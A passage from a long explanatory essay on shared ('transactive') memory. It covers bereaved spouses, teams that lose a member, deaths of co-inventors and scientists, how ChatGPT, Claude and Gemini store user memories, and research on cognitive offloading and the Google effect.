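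These were the correlations with grief at 18 months, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Reported at 18 months | Partners | Adult children |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared memory before the death | .027 | .252 |
| Everyday memory failures now | .353 | .523 |

Partners who remembered sharing a great deal grieved no more than partners who remembered sharing little, but those who grieved more reported more memory failures. When the researchers combined the two groups and allowed for how much people had grieved at two months, memory failures were still associated with lasting grief, but shared memory was not. People who still felt merged with the dead person grieved more at 18 months, though how merged they had felt before the death made no difference by then.

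Harris and colleagues suggest that people who dwell on a loss pay less attention to their surroundings, and that this may explain the memory failures better than the loss of a transactive memory system does. That is plausible, but their analysis can't settle it. They examined how shared memory and memory failures each related to grief, but not how they related to each other, which is the link that matters most here. A widow who grieves no more than average might still have trouble finding papers that her husband filed.

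On average, partners reported slightly more shared memory than adult children did (53.2 against 52.1) but fewer memory failures (9.2 against 11.6, on a scale that goes up to 52). If losing a shared memory caused most of these failures, partners should have reported more of them. The comparison is weak, though, because the children were 25 years younger and presumably led very different lives.

The measures also have problems. People were describing a relationship that had ended 18 months earlier, and the Australian interviews showed that even couples who are still together can badly misjudge how much they rely on each other. The questions about memory failures cover general absent-mindedness, not the subjects the dead partner used to handle. People reported their grief and their memory failures at the same time, so low mood may have made them judge their memory more harshly. Without a comparison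 group of people who had not been bereaved, we can't tell whether a score of 9.2 is high for a 71-year-old Dane.

### Other explanations

A death brings many changes at once, and several of them could harm memory. They should do so in different ways:

| Possible cause | What should get worse | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lost shared memory | The partner's subjects, much more than the survivor's own | At once, then easing as the survivor learns |
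| Preoccupation with the loss | Anything that needs attention | While grief is intense |
| Depression | Memory and concentration in general | As mood worsens, easing as it lifts |
| Stress | Mainly the learning of new things | Early, but possibly for good |
| Loneliness | General ability, mostly in people with little other support | Gradually |
| Lost stimulation | General ability | Gradually, growing over the years |
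| Shared ill health | General ability | Before the death as well as after |

There is also evidence for preoccupation from outside Aarhus. *Meaning-Centred Coping Predicted Lower Depressive Symptoms among Caregivers with Complicated Grief* cites research linking severe, lasting grief to poorer attention, and notes that people find it hard to concentrate when thoughts of the loss keep intruding.

Depression is common after a partner's death. In the Indian survey, recently widowed people had about 1.6 times the odds of depression that married people had. But depression doesn't seem to explain most of the decline. Biddle and colleagues found that widowed people declined faster even after adjustment for depression, though nobody in their sample was depressed at the start. In *Depression and Cognitive Decline of Older Adults in the Transition to Widowhood*, Zhao, Martin and Lee (2019) followed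 1,822 widowed Americans and found that poor cognition predicted later depression more strongly than depression predicted later poor cognition.

The case for stress as a cause of memory loss is mostly biological. Xiang and colleagues describe a theory that emotional trauma raises the level of stress hormones, which shrink the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories. Their survey didn't measure these hormones, so it can't show whether this happened.

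Loneliness may depend more on the quality of a person's relationships than on the number. In Japan, both widows and widowers became more socially active after their partner died, but only the men lost social support. *Widowhood and Cognitive Decline* (Zhang, Liu and Hsieh, 2023) reports preliminary results that widowed men with more strained friendships declined faster, a pattern not found in widowed women or married people. In the Harvard study, neither social engagement nor the number of close relationships explained the widowed people's decline.

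Spouses also keep each other's minds busy. *The influence of widowhood and social engagement on cognitive impairment* describes everyday interaction in a marriage as mentally stimulating, and a slow loss of that stimulation would fit the wide gap among Chinese men widowed for more than 20 years. This cause is the hardest to separate from lost shared memory, because the same conversations stimulate spouses and help them remember. When Rudy loses Lulu, he loses the person who could help him remember Peachland and also a daily reason to search his memory.

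Some changes that follow a partner's death may even help. Koichiro Shiba, the senior author of the Japanese study, points out that women in Japan are much more likely to be their spouse's main carer, and that for some the death may partly be a relief. That might also be why American women widowed later in life scored higher than before, although *Life after loss* doesn't establish the reason.

### How a study could isolate lost shared memory

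A study of lost shared memory would have to begin while both partners were alive. Researchers would ask each couple who handles what, then test them with practical questions about those tasks, such as when the insurance is due or who to call about the boiler. The partners would answer together and then separately. After a death, the survivor would answer the same questions, perhaps at one month, six months and a year.

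Suppose that Ruth and Tom together can answer 18 of 20 questions about Ruth's subjects, and that Tom can answer 10 of them alone. After Ruth dies, he can answer eight. Compared with what the couple could do, he is down by 10 answers:

(18 − 10) + (10 − 8) = 8 + 2 = 10

Tom never knew eight of those answers, but that didn't matter while he could ask Ruth. He has forgotten only the other two. If he also forgot two answers on his own subjects, the likely cause would be something general, such as grief or poor sleep. In that case, Ruth's death would have deprived him of a lot of knowledge but done little damage to his memory.

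The researchers would also need to give Tom new information, some about his subjects and some about Ruth's, and ask him about it a week later. If he kept missing only the information about Ruth's subjects, that would support the prediction that survivors don't start storing what their partner used to store. Standard memory tests and measures of grief, mood, sleep and social contact would help rule out other causes.

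Two comparison groups would also help. Couples who were both still alive would show the effects of ageing and repeated testing. People who had lost a close friend or sibling who lived elsewhere would show the effects of grief without the loss of the person who kept the diary.

Even then, couples who divide up more of their remembering might differ from other couples in ways the researchers hadn't measured. To deal with this, researchers could randomly assign half the couples to spend a few afternoons teaching each other their subjects and writing down where everything is. If the survivors in those couples later managed better on their partner's subjects than other survivors, but grieved just as much and did no better on word lists, the teaching and notes would have replaced part of the shared memory.

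Such a study would be slow and awkward to run. Only 6.2% of the people in Tromsø lost a spouse in seven or eight years, so the study would need a very large sample or much older couples. Asking couples what each knows might also prompt them to tell each other, which would help them but shrink the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

### What could carry over to a machine

Losing an AI assistant could cause almost the same loss of details as losing a partner, because this loss requires only that a person let something else keep the details and can no longer get at them. The person could also fail to start storing new information. Someone who has let an assistant track deadlines for years may go on ignoring them for a while after it has gone.

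A person can't share ill health with an AI assistant as they can with a partner, but research on assistants could still run into the same statistical problem. People who come to rely heavily on an assistant may already differ from people who don't, and a study that tests them only afterwards could mistake that earlier difference for damage, as a simple comparison would have done in Tromsø.

Whether losing an assistant causes preoccupation, depression or loneliness probably depends on what it meant to the person. Some people have grieved over a discontinued AI model, and their attention may suffer as a bereaved person's does. Someone who used an assistant for spreadsheets is more likely to be annoyed than to grieve. Losing one just before a deadline would be stressful, but it is hard to imagine it being as stressful as a spouse's death.

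Losing an assistant could give a person less mental exercise if they had used it to argue through ideas, or more if they had left most of their thinking to it and now had to do more themselves.

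## What happens to a team when it loses a member who knew things the others did not?

Researchers can't randomly assign widowhood, but they can remove a member from randomly chosen teams. The teams that lose someone should then resemble the teams that don't, whereas widowed people often differed from married people before the death. Laboratory teammates who met an hour ago also have little reason to grieve. Outside the laboratory, a colleague's sudden death is closer to chance than most widowhood, because colleagues don't usually share a home, a diet or a smoking habit. Most people also grieve less for a colleague than for a spouse.

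Laboratory teams share one small task for a short time. The experiments are good evidence of how a division of knowledge breaks down, but they can't show how much people lose when that division has lasted for decades.

### Training together

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in threes, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. After studying videotapes of the groups, the researchers attributed most of the advantage to transactive memory.

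Much of what people gain by training together may be location information, meaning knowledge of what each of the others is good at, which they can also get by being told. Kush (2016), in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, describes two later experiments that make it less likely that the benefit came from being more at ease with one another or having more practice at teamwork. In 1996, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan found that people lost the benefit of group training when they moved to a different group, whereas they should have kept a general skill at teamwork. In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky told group members what each of the others was good at, and these groups did as well as groups that had trained together.

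### When only one member changes

A team that loses one of its three members keeps most of its shared history, but it may do worse than a team of strangers. *Group cognition, membership change, and performance* (Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues, 2007) found, by Kush's account, that groups with one new member did worse than both groups that had stayed together and groups whose membership had changed completely. A lack of shared history can't explain why they did worse than the completely new groups, which had even less of it.

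The researchers attributed this to the remaining members keeping their old division of labour and assuming that the newcomer would do whatever the departed member had done, whether or not it suited the newcomer's skills. Imagine an office in which Ana deals with suppliers, Ben with the computers and Cleo with the accounts. Cleo leaves, and her replacement, Dev, knows a great deal about computers and little about accounts. Ana and Ben send him the invoices because Cleo always handled them, and Ben keeps struggling with the computers. Together the three know enough to run the office fairly well, but they give the work to the wrong people.

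A group of strangers has a different problem. *The Effects of Manipulating Salience of Expertise and Membership Change*, a dissertation on transactive memory, considers several ways a complete reshuffle might do harm. People may stop concentrating on their own subjects because they no longer know whether they are the best at them. They may all try to memorise the same things, or fail to defer to whoever knows the answer. Strangers have a reason to ask who knows what, but Ana and Ben don't see one because they think they already know.

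But replacing one member doesn't always harm a team. Kush had 68 groups of three build an electrical circuit from 30 parts. Half the groups had trained together and half had trained as individuals. Partway through, he replaced a randomly chosen member in some of the groups with someone who had trained alone. The average group made 5.5 errors. Training together reduced errors by about 2.7, but replacing a member had no significant effect on errors or on how strong the groups said their transactive memory system was.

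Kush noticed that groups with a newcomer usually began by asking one another how the practice round had gone, which led them to discuss who was good at what. Groups that had kept all their members mostly skipped this conversation. He suggests the conversation let the groups rebuild their transactive memory within minutes. This is plausible for a ten-minute task on which everyone had the same instruction, but rebuilding would presumably take longer in an office where each person had spent years on a different job.

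### Who can talk to whom

Kush's dissertation also gives a full account of an experiment later published as *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018). In the experiment, 109 groups of four had to build a small program for sorting and filtering news items. The members sat in separate rooms and could communicate only by instant message. In fully connected groups, anyone could write to anyone, while in hub groups, three members could write only to the fourth, who passed messages on.

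Each of the four members received instructions about a different part of the software, so the group needed all of them. After a 30-minute practice, the researchers replaced one member in some of the groups with a newcomer who had read the same instructions as the person who left. These groups therefore still had all the knowledge in the instructions. They had lost only the departed member's practice with the others and whatever the others had learned about that person.

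The groups then had 30 minutes to build the program and, in most cases, five minutes to think of new features for it. Afterwards, they filled in a 15-question survey on their transactive memory:

| Measure | Fully connected groups | Hub groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transactive memory score, same members | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Transactive memory score, one member replaced | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Estimated change in errors after a replacement | +0.7 | −1.6 |
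| Estimated change in new features after a replacement | −1.3 | +1.4 |

The average group made about two errors and thought of about four features, so these changes are fairly large. The difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant, but the extra errors in fully connected groups were not significant on their own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect of losing a member depends on how a team communicates than that the loss harms fully connected teams.

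Hub groups directed a much larger share of their messages to the newcomer. In one fully connected group, a member complained to another that the newcomer was doing something random, apparently without asking the newcomer about it. In a hub group, a member told the newcomer how far they had got, explained another member's idea and passed on the newcomer's suggestion. People in hub groups had few others to write to, so they were less likely to ignore anyone. Their roles were also simple enough for a newcomer to grasp quickly. Hub groups averaged 1.2 errors whether the newcomer replaced the person at the hub or someone else.

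Fully connected groups did better while they kept the same members, probably because they could adapt their way of working to those members. A newcomer would find these adaptations the hardest thing to see. A long marriage is an extreme case, since the couple may have worked out their arrangement over decades without ever describing it.

### When a co-inventor dies

Patent records let researchers follow people for years after a loss, which they can't do in experiments. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined these records with tax records to study 4,714 American inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. The two groups' earnings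 and patents had followed similar paths before the deaths.

Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors were earning about 4% less than they would have otherwise, or roughly $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. Both gaps had grown gradually.

The researchers checked whether the death had simply disrupted the employer. It apparently hadn't, because inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the deceased lost nothing, and their patenting rose slightly. Surviving co-inventors lost more if a larger share of their patents had been joint work with the deceased. Their patent output fell by about 9% overall but by only about 3% excluding patents made with the deceased, so most of the loss was joint work that no longer happened.

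Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to team-specific capital, which they define as skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only in a particular working relationship. They found that its value grew as people worked together, which fits the idea that colleagues learn how to use each other's knowledge. But they inferred this from earnings and patents and did not measure who knew what. A survivor may also have lost a source of ideas, a critic or someone to share the work.

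### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, and 5,267 of their co-authors. The researchers matched nearly all of the co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-author had lived. After the death, co-authors published about 8% less, weighted by the standing of the journals. The fall was about 5% when papers written with the dead scientist were left out. It became statistically significant only after three or four years, and the researchers found no sign of recovery.

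Azoulay and colleagues think this lack of recovery counts against grief as the explanation. They also doubt that the main cause was teams losing skills in the middle of a project. The average pair had last published together more than nine years before the death, and close or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than others. People who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's lost the most, and the researchers conclude that these people had lost a source of ideas.

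That is a loss of someone else's knowledge, but not quite the loss of a transactive memory system. A biologist who last wrote a paper with a colleague nine years ago probably doesn't rely on that colleague to remember where the samples are. The inventors are a closer match, because the strength of their collaboration did predict the loss. Even so, the typical surviving inventor had shared only one patent with the person who died.

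The timing also fits poorly with lost details as the cause, because they should cause the most trouble at the start, while the damage among inventors and scientists grew for years. Projects already under way could explain the delay, since they keep producing results for a while, and Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline was less gradual in fields where inventions take less time. The lack of recovery is harder to explain by missing facts alone, because people could look up or relearn many of them within eight years. A colleague's judgement, or years of practice at working together, would be much harder to replace.

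Losing a member may hurt collaborators without hurting everyone in the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in that scientist's field, while outsiders published markedly more.

### Lost knowledge and leftover arrangements

A team that loses a member can therefore lose both what only that person knew and a division of labour that worked because of who was in the team. The remaining members may keep using that division of labour after it has stopped working. The deaths of inventors and scientists involve both losses, but the experiment with instant messages comes close to isolating the second, because the newcomer had the same instructions as the person who left.

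Bankruptcies help separate the loss of a team from the loss of its members' knowledge, since the former colleagues are usually still alive. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that American inventors who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. Bankruptcy disrupts much more than teams, but this pattern suggests that people can lose something valuable when a team breaks up, even if everyone's knowledge still exists.

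### What helped teams recover

The simplest remedy was to have people think about who knew what. When Lewis and colleagues prompted members to reflect on their expertise, replacing one of them no longer did harm. Kush's groups seem to have done something similar without prompting. A change of membership may sometimes even help, because it makes people examine how they work. In *Membership Matters*, Arrow and McGrath (1993) followed 22 small groups and found that those with a temporary guest or an absent member did better on a task that required them to reflect on their own group.

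Changing roles also seemed to help those of Kush's groups that had received a newcomer and had a weak or average transactive memory system. Among these, groups in which one member took on a different role made fewer errors. Among groups that had kept the same members and had a weak system, those that changed roles made more errors. Kush didn't assign the role changes, so the groups that made them may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense for a team to reconsider everyone's job when one person leaves, and not just fill the gap. Similarly, someone who switches AI assistants may do better to reconsider how to divide the work than to give the new assistant exactly the jobs that the old one did well.

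These remedies mainly repair the arrangement, and they help less when nobody left on the team has the lost knowledge. Kush cites a 2014 experiment in which groups coped with losing a relatively unskilled member but did badly after losing a highly skilled one, whether their transactive memory system was strong or weak. If only Cleo understood the accounts, Ana and Ben can find out quite quickly that Dev doesn't, but one of the three will still have to learn them.

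## How far is an AI assistant like a human memory partner?

Ana, Ben and Cleo had each learned what to expect of the others. Someone who has used an assistant for years has probably learned what to expect of it too. Whether the assistant has also learned what to expect of that person depends on what information it keeps about them.

### What the main assistants keep

The language model that writes an assistant's replies holds general knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The assistant keeps information about Tom as text in a separate store, and the software adds some of this text to the model's input before it answers him. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, call the first kind of memory parametric and the second non-parametric.

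When ChatGPT began storing memories of its users in 2024, it kept them as a list of short notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it usually needed a strong cue to write one, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and picks out what to keep. A rebuilt version, released in June 2026, writes a summary of the user and keeps revising it.

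Other assistants do this differently. The comparison below draws on help pages from OpenAI (*Memory in ChatGPT*), Anthropic (*Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*) and Google (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Information about Gemini's newest feature comes from the Tom's Guide article *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

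| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A summary that it revises from past chats, and separate saved notes | Short files on separate topics, which it writes during a chat | Facts that the user enters or asks it to save |
| What else it can draw on | Past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, for paying users | Past chats, connected apps |
| What the user can see | The summary, which may leave things out, and some of the sources behind a reply | Every topic file, and links to any past chats it cites | A summary, since November 2026, and a label on replies that use saved facts |
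| How to remove a fact | Delete the saved note, the chat and any other copy | Delete or edit the topic file | Delete the saved fact |

Users may not realize that deleting a chat doesn't delete everything the assistant saved from it. Claude keeps the topic files it wrote from the chat, and ChatGPT keeps any separate note. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes a fact less likely to come up but doesn't delete the original. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app to delete all the chats that contain it.

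An assistant doesn't read everything it has stored before each reply. ChatGPT looks for stored material when doing so is likely to improve the answer. Claude can search old chats for relevant passages and add them to what the model reads, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. So a fact can be stored and still not reach the conversation, much as Peachland was in Rudy's memory but didn't come to mind.

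### How stored memory fails

Some facts go out of date. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore because it has an old note about a trip there. The 2026 version is supposed to change "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore" once the date has passed.

ChatGPT's memory has improved but is still far from reliable. On OpenAI's own tests, its score for recalling facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Over the same period, its score for following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Nobody has given spouses the same tests, so it is hard to say how a human memory partner would compare.

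Summaries also lose detail. In the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* on OpenAI's user forum, a user called Deltarune complained that an automatic summary cannot preserve exact instructions and exceptions. Another user had saved notes on stock, certificates, price ranges and clients, and feared that a summary would reduce them to "the user works in jewelry". An OpenAI representative replied that the company does not intend the summary to replace saved memories. Most people who post on such a forum have a complaint, so the thread can't show how common the problem is.

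In Wegner and colleagues' terms, a summary like that keeps the higher-order information (the topic) and drops the lower-order information (the details). The jeweller already knows that they work in jewellery, but they left the details to the assistant. If the assistant has only the topic, nobody has the details. Ruth and Tom lost the plumber's number in the same way, and the jeweller will probably notice the loss just as late.

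In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) argues that an assistant can also become less useful as its memories pile up, and recommends clearing them out regularly.

### Which parts of a partnership are there?

**Known areas of expertise.** Ruth's subject is insurance and Tom's is the water supply. An assistant will answer questions on nearly anything, so Tom has little reason to keep track of what it is good at, and his directory may shrink to a single entry, the assistant. That entry covers two kinds of knowledge. The first is general, such as how home insurance works. It comes from the model, and a rival assistant could tell him much the same. The second is specific to him, such as what his own policy covers, and the assistant has it only if he has told it or given it access to the papers. If he lost this assistant, he would need to replace only the second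 kind, but he may never have had a reason to tell them apart.

Many users trust an assistant's expertise, sometimes more than they should. But Tom's trust in Ruth comes from thirty years of watching her get the bills right and the birthdays wrong. He has less chance to learn what an assistant gets right and wrong, and whatever he learns may stop being true when the company changes the model.

Assistants come closest to a human memory partner in coordination. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide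 what's in it* describes someone who plans a conference in a chat and then hands the budget to Cowork, a part of Claude that carries out longer tasks. Cowork already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. Companies pick their best examples, but the assistants in these two resemble the Australian wives who kept the diary and told their husbands what was in it without being asked.

An assistant can take on **agreed responsibility for remembering** only in part. Tom can tell Claude to remember something, which is a bit like hearing Ruth say "I'll deal with that". But Anthropic does not let Claude save financial account numbers or government ID numbers to memory, even on request. Claude tells the user when it can't save something for this reason, so Tom knows that he is still responsible for remembering it.

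Assistants store most memories without any such exchange. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every conversation, and users aren't told which details it leaves out. In March, Tom may mention his renewal date and assume that ChatGPT has stored it. Ruth might also forget the date, but she would know that she was supposed to remember it, and Tom could ask her about it in April.

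**Knowledge of what the other knows.** Tom can read Claude's list of topics, which he can't do with Ruth's memory. ChatGPT's summary gives him a rougher idea because it may leave things out. An assistant has very little information about what Tom knows. It can store his job and how he likes his reports, but if he has never mentioned something, it can't tell whether he knows it. Lulu, by contrast, could shout back "near Kelowna or Penticton" because she had a fair idea of what would help Rudy remember.

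An assistant can store information about which other people know what, though. Anthropic says that Claude remembers the people in a user's work and life. If Tom has mentioned that Ruth handles the insurance, the assistant could remind him to ask her about it, and perhaps to do so while she is still available.

**A shared past.** Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* compares Gemini's memory to working with "a partner who's already up to speed". Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects to this kind of marketing. He argues that a log, unlike a friend, doesn't forget, misremember or check in, and that it contains more of a system's interpretation of what people meant than of what they said.

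His second point is good, but the first overrates the machines, since ChatGPT's memory also loses details and gets things wrong. The larger difference is that an assistant was present only for the conversations. Even after five years of talking with Tom about his life, his assistant would have only his account of the holiday and any photographs or emails he lets it use. Ruth shares his life, and can recall a part of the holiday that he never noticed.

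**Being changed by the exchange.** When Lulu comes up with Peachland, both she and Rudy are more likely to remember it next time. Conversation changes an assistant mainly by changing the text it has stored. OpenAI may also use chats to train later models if the user's settings allow it, but those models serve everyone, not Tom in particular. If Tom turns memory off, he gets the same model without the notes, whereas a wife's memories can't be separated from her in this way.

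Because of this separation, a user can lose the notes and keep the model, as Bucher did with his folders, or keep the notes while the company replaces the model that reads them. But when Ruth dies, Tom loses her knowledge, her judgement and her way of working with him all at once.

### Does the person need the assistant more than it needs them?

Dorri and Zwick think the difference in memory gives one side power over the other. They define memory power asymmetry as an imbalance in which one party is far better able to record, keep, retrieve and connect the history of a relationship, and can use that history selectively in ways the other can't. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a refused loan. The company produces the archived conversations, and the customer has nothing to counter them with.

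Dorri and Zwick's argument about dependence starts from Emerson's 1962 sociological theory. One party's power over another grows as the second comes to need something the first controls, and shrinks if the second can get it elsewhere. Here, the user needs access to the shared history. A user lets the assistant keep track of promises, preferences and past decisions because it does this well. After some years the user can't easily manage without these records, while the assistant can still function without the user's memory. They expect the imbalance to be worse when the assistant covers many parts of a person's life, when the person can't take the history to a rival, and when the person comes to believe they couldn't cope alone.

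The paper is theoretical and presents no data. Its claims are propositions for others to test, including one that people's well-being rises with a moderate amount of AI memory and falls again with a lot of it.

Marriages provide a rough test because many are lopsided too. The Australian husband relied on his wife to remember the children's telephone numbers, while she could presumably have phoned them without his help. By Dorri and Zwick's reasoning, this gave her power over him.

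Perhaps she did have a little, but a couple depend on each other for much more than memory. Ruth may not need Tom to remember the insurance, but she needs him to turn off the water, and she would miss him. If she made his life difficult by withholding the policy number, she would have to live with the result. One partner can do most of the remembering in a marriage while the two depend on each other fairly equally overall. But some people do control a husband or wife by keeping them ignorant of the money. In those marriages, the gap in knowledge does harm because one partner wants to use it and the other can't easily leave.

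The same two conditions matter for an assistant. The company behind it loses very little when one user leaves, and may profit if leaving is hard. That is a better reason for concern than the gap in memory alone, and it would apply even if the assistant's memory were poor.

Two steps in the argument need qualifying. Dorri and Zwick write that the digital partner "never forgets", which fits a company's archive of old chats better than it fits the assistant in conversation. Users can usually read that archive too, until someone deletes it. And although an assistant can function without a user's memory, it needs that person's knowledge to be of much use to them. Without information from the photographer, ChatGPT could produce only the general shopping list. The assistant isn't harmed if it is of no use, however.

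### What studies of mixed teams have found

Hardly any research has looked for a transactive memory system with a machine as a member. The most detailed study, *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents* (Hopf, Nahr and colleagues, 2025), examined two conversational agents built on MobileCoach, a software platform for health programmes. MAX helped asthma patients aged 10 to 15 and linked them with their parents and health professionals. It handled more than 99% of the conversations with the children without human help. PEACH gave ten weeks of coaching to people who wanted to change a personality trait, for instance to become more conscientious.

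The researchers used interviews with doctors, asthma experts and the platform's developers, along with user feedback and study documents. They asked whether people treated an agent as external memory, like a shared database, or as a member of the team's transactive memory. They concluded that people used the agent as part of the team's transactive memory if it could handle the complexity of the task, and otherwise as external memory.

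This description seems right, and it suggests that the same assistant could be a partner for one task and a notebook for another. But the evidence is people's accounts of how they worked, which the researchers interpreted with the theory in mind. The study didn't measure what the teams remembered with and without the agent. Hopf and colleagues also count a team as hybrid only if it has at least two humans, so their conclusion doesn't directly cover one person with an assistant. For individuals, they cite a 2011 study suggesting that people treat search engines as part of their transactive memory.

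McWilliams and Randolph (2024), in *Transactive memory systems in superteams*, surveyed Americans who worked in virtual teams and used an intelligent assistant in their collaboration software. People who reported a stronger transactive memory system also trusted the assistant more, and those who trusted it more reported sharing more knowledge. McWilliams and Randolph (2026), in *Trust in AI-Augmented Virtual Teams*, propose a further study to separate trust in the assistant from trust in colleagues, but have no results yet.

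People can have trust without the other parts of a shared memory. Tom may trust a doctor he met ten minutes ago, but they haven't divided up the work of remembering anything. A survey can't show whether Tom has stopped keeping track of something because his assistant does it, or whether the assistant actually has the information. In *Teamwork makes the dream work*, Rubin (2025) considers it an open question whether teams of people and AI systems can develop a transactive memory system.

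The team experiments suggest a way to test this. After some months, researchers could replace a person's assistant with an identical model with an empty memory. If the person and the assistant had divided up the remembering, the person should do worse on the subjects they had left to the assistant and about as well as before on everything else. A general decline would suggest that the person had only lost a convenient tool.

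### Could an assistant be part of someone's mind?

Philosophers have disputed for decades whether a memory aid can be part of a person's mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her. If her belief about the address is part of her mind even when she isn't thinking about it, then the belief stored in Otto's notebook is part of his.

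If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking Otto's notebook is closer to injuring him than to stealing from him. They allow that a partner could play the same role in an unusually interdependent couple, so someone who is widowed might also lose part of their own mind.

The main objection, which Adams and Aizawa pressed, is that something can be closely connected to a thinking process without being part of it. Otto's notebook affects what he thinks, but so do his spectacles. On this view, if he loses the notebook, he loses a very useful object but his mind is unchanged. He can't find the museum whichever view is right, so the dispute matters more for how seriously others should take the loss and what they owe him.

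Clark returned to the idea in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is human nature to build thinking systems that combine the brain with outside resources. But not everything a person consults qualifies. In the original argument, Otto always has his notebook with him, can use it easily, and automatically believes what he reads in it. Each fact is also there because he accepted it at some point.

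An assistant on a phone can meet the first two conditions, and for some users the third, but the last is harder to meet. A note that a user told ChatGPT to save is much like a line in Otto's notebook. But a summary that software writes from old chats and later revises may contain things the user never said, has never read and would not agree with. The forum users who wanted their own notes back were, in effect, asking for something closer to Otto's notebook.

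## What do people stop remembering when an assistant can remember for them, and do they notice?

Otto keeps a notebook because he can't rely on his own memory, but most people who use an AI assistant could remember much of what they leave to it if they tried. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. They have studied it mostly with computers, search engines and written lists, and only recently with AI.

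### The search-engine effect

Wegner, who had helped develop the theory of transactive memory for couples, later asked whether computers had taken over part of a partner's role. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments. In one, people answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. Then, while holding a six-digit number in mind, they pressed a key to show whether each word they saw was red or blue. They responded more slowly to words like "Google" than to words like "Target", especially after the hard questions. The researchers concluded that a hard question makes people think of the internet, and that this distracts them when a related word appears.

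In the other experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and they remembered fewer of them if they expected to be able to look them up later. They were better at remembering where to find the statements than what they said, much as Tom is with the insurance papers.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with coloured words for a 2018 project that retested 21 studies from *Science* and *Nature*. They found no significant effect, even though they had 234 participants and the original had 46. Sparrow objected that the replication showed people the same words repeatedly and gave them one number to remember for a whole block of words, while the original used a new number for each word. She also thought the computer terms, which dated from 2006 and included AltaVista and Netscape, were obsolete.

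In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, Hesselmann (2020) tried again with these objections in mind. He used a new number for each word, showed no word twice and chose up-to-date German words that people strongly associated with the internet. He tested 117 people and analysed the 89 who were closest in age to the original students. After hard questions, they took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words, so there was no sign of the predicted delay. The data were about five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did.

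Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, respond to the failed replications by treating the whole 2011 paper as history rather than evidence. That seems too harsh, because Camerer's team and Hesselmann both tested the claim that hard questions make people think of computers, but not whether people remember less of what they expect to look up.

The second claim has better support. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found that people remembered less of what a computer had saved than of what it had deleted, but only if they had seen in a practice round that saving worked. The difference disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. A second experiment found the effect again with trivia on ten topics.

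The one available meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combines 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and describes the average effect as moderate, though individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. That average can't show how much less people recall, because it pools memory tests with brain measurements, habits of internet use and people's opinions of their own minds.

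There is also little reason to think the effect is special to the internet. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that the 2011 study hadn't involved the internet at all, and that people might have remembered just as little if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. This makes the study more useful for the comparison with couples. If people forget whatever they trust someone or something else to keep, an assistant should have the same effect as Ruth.

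### Taking away a store that people trust

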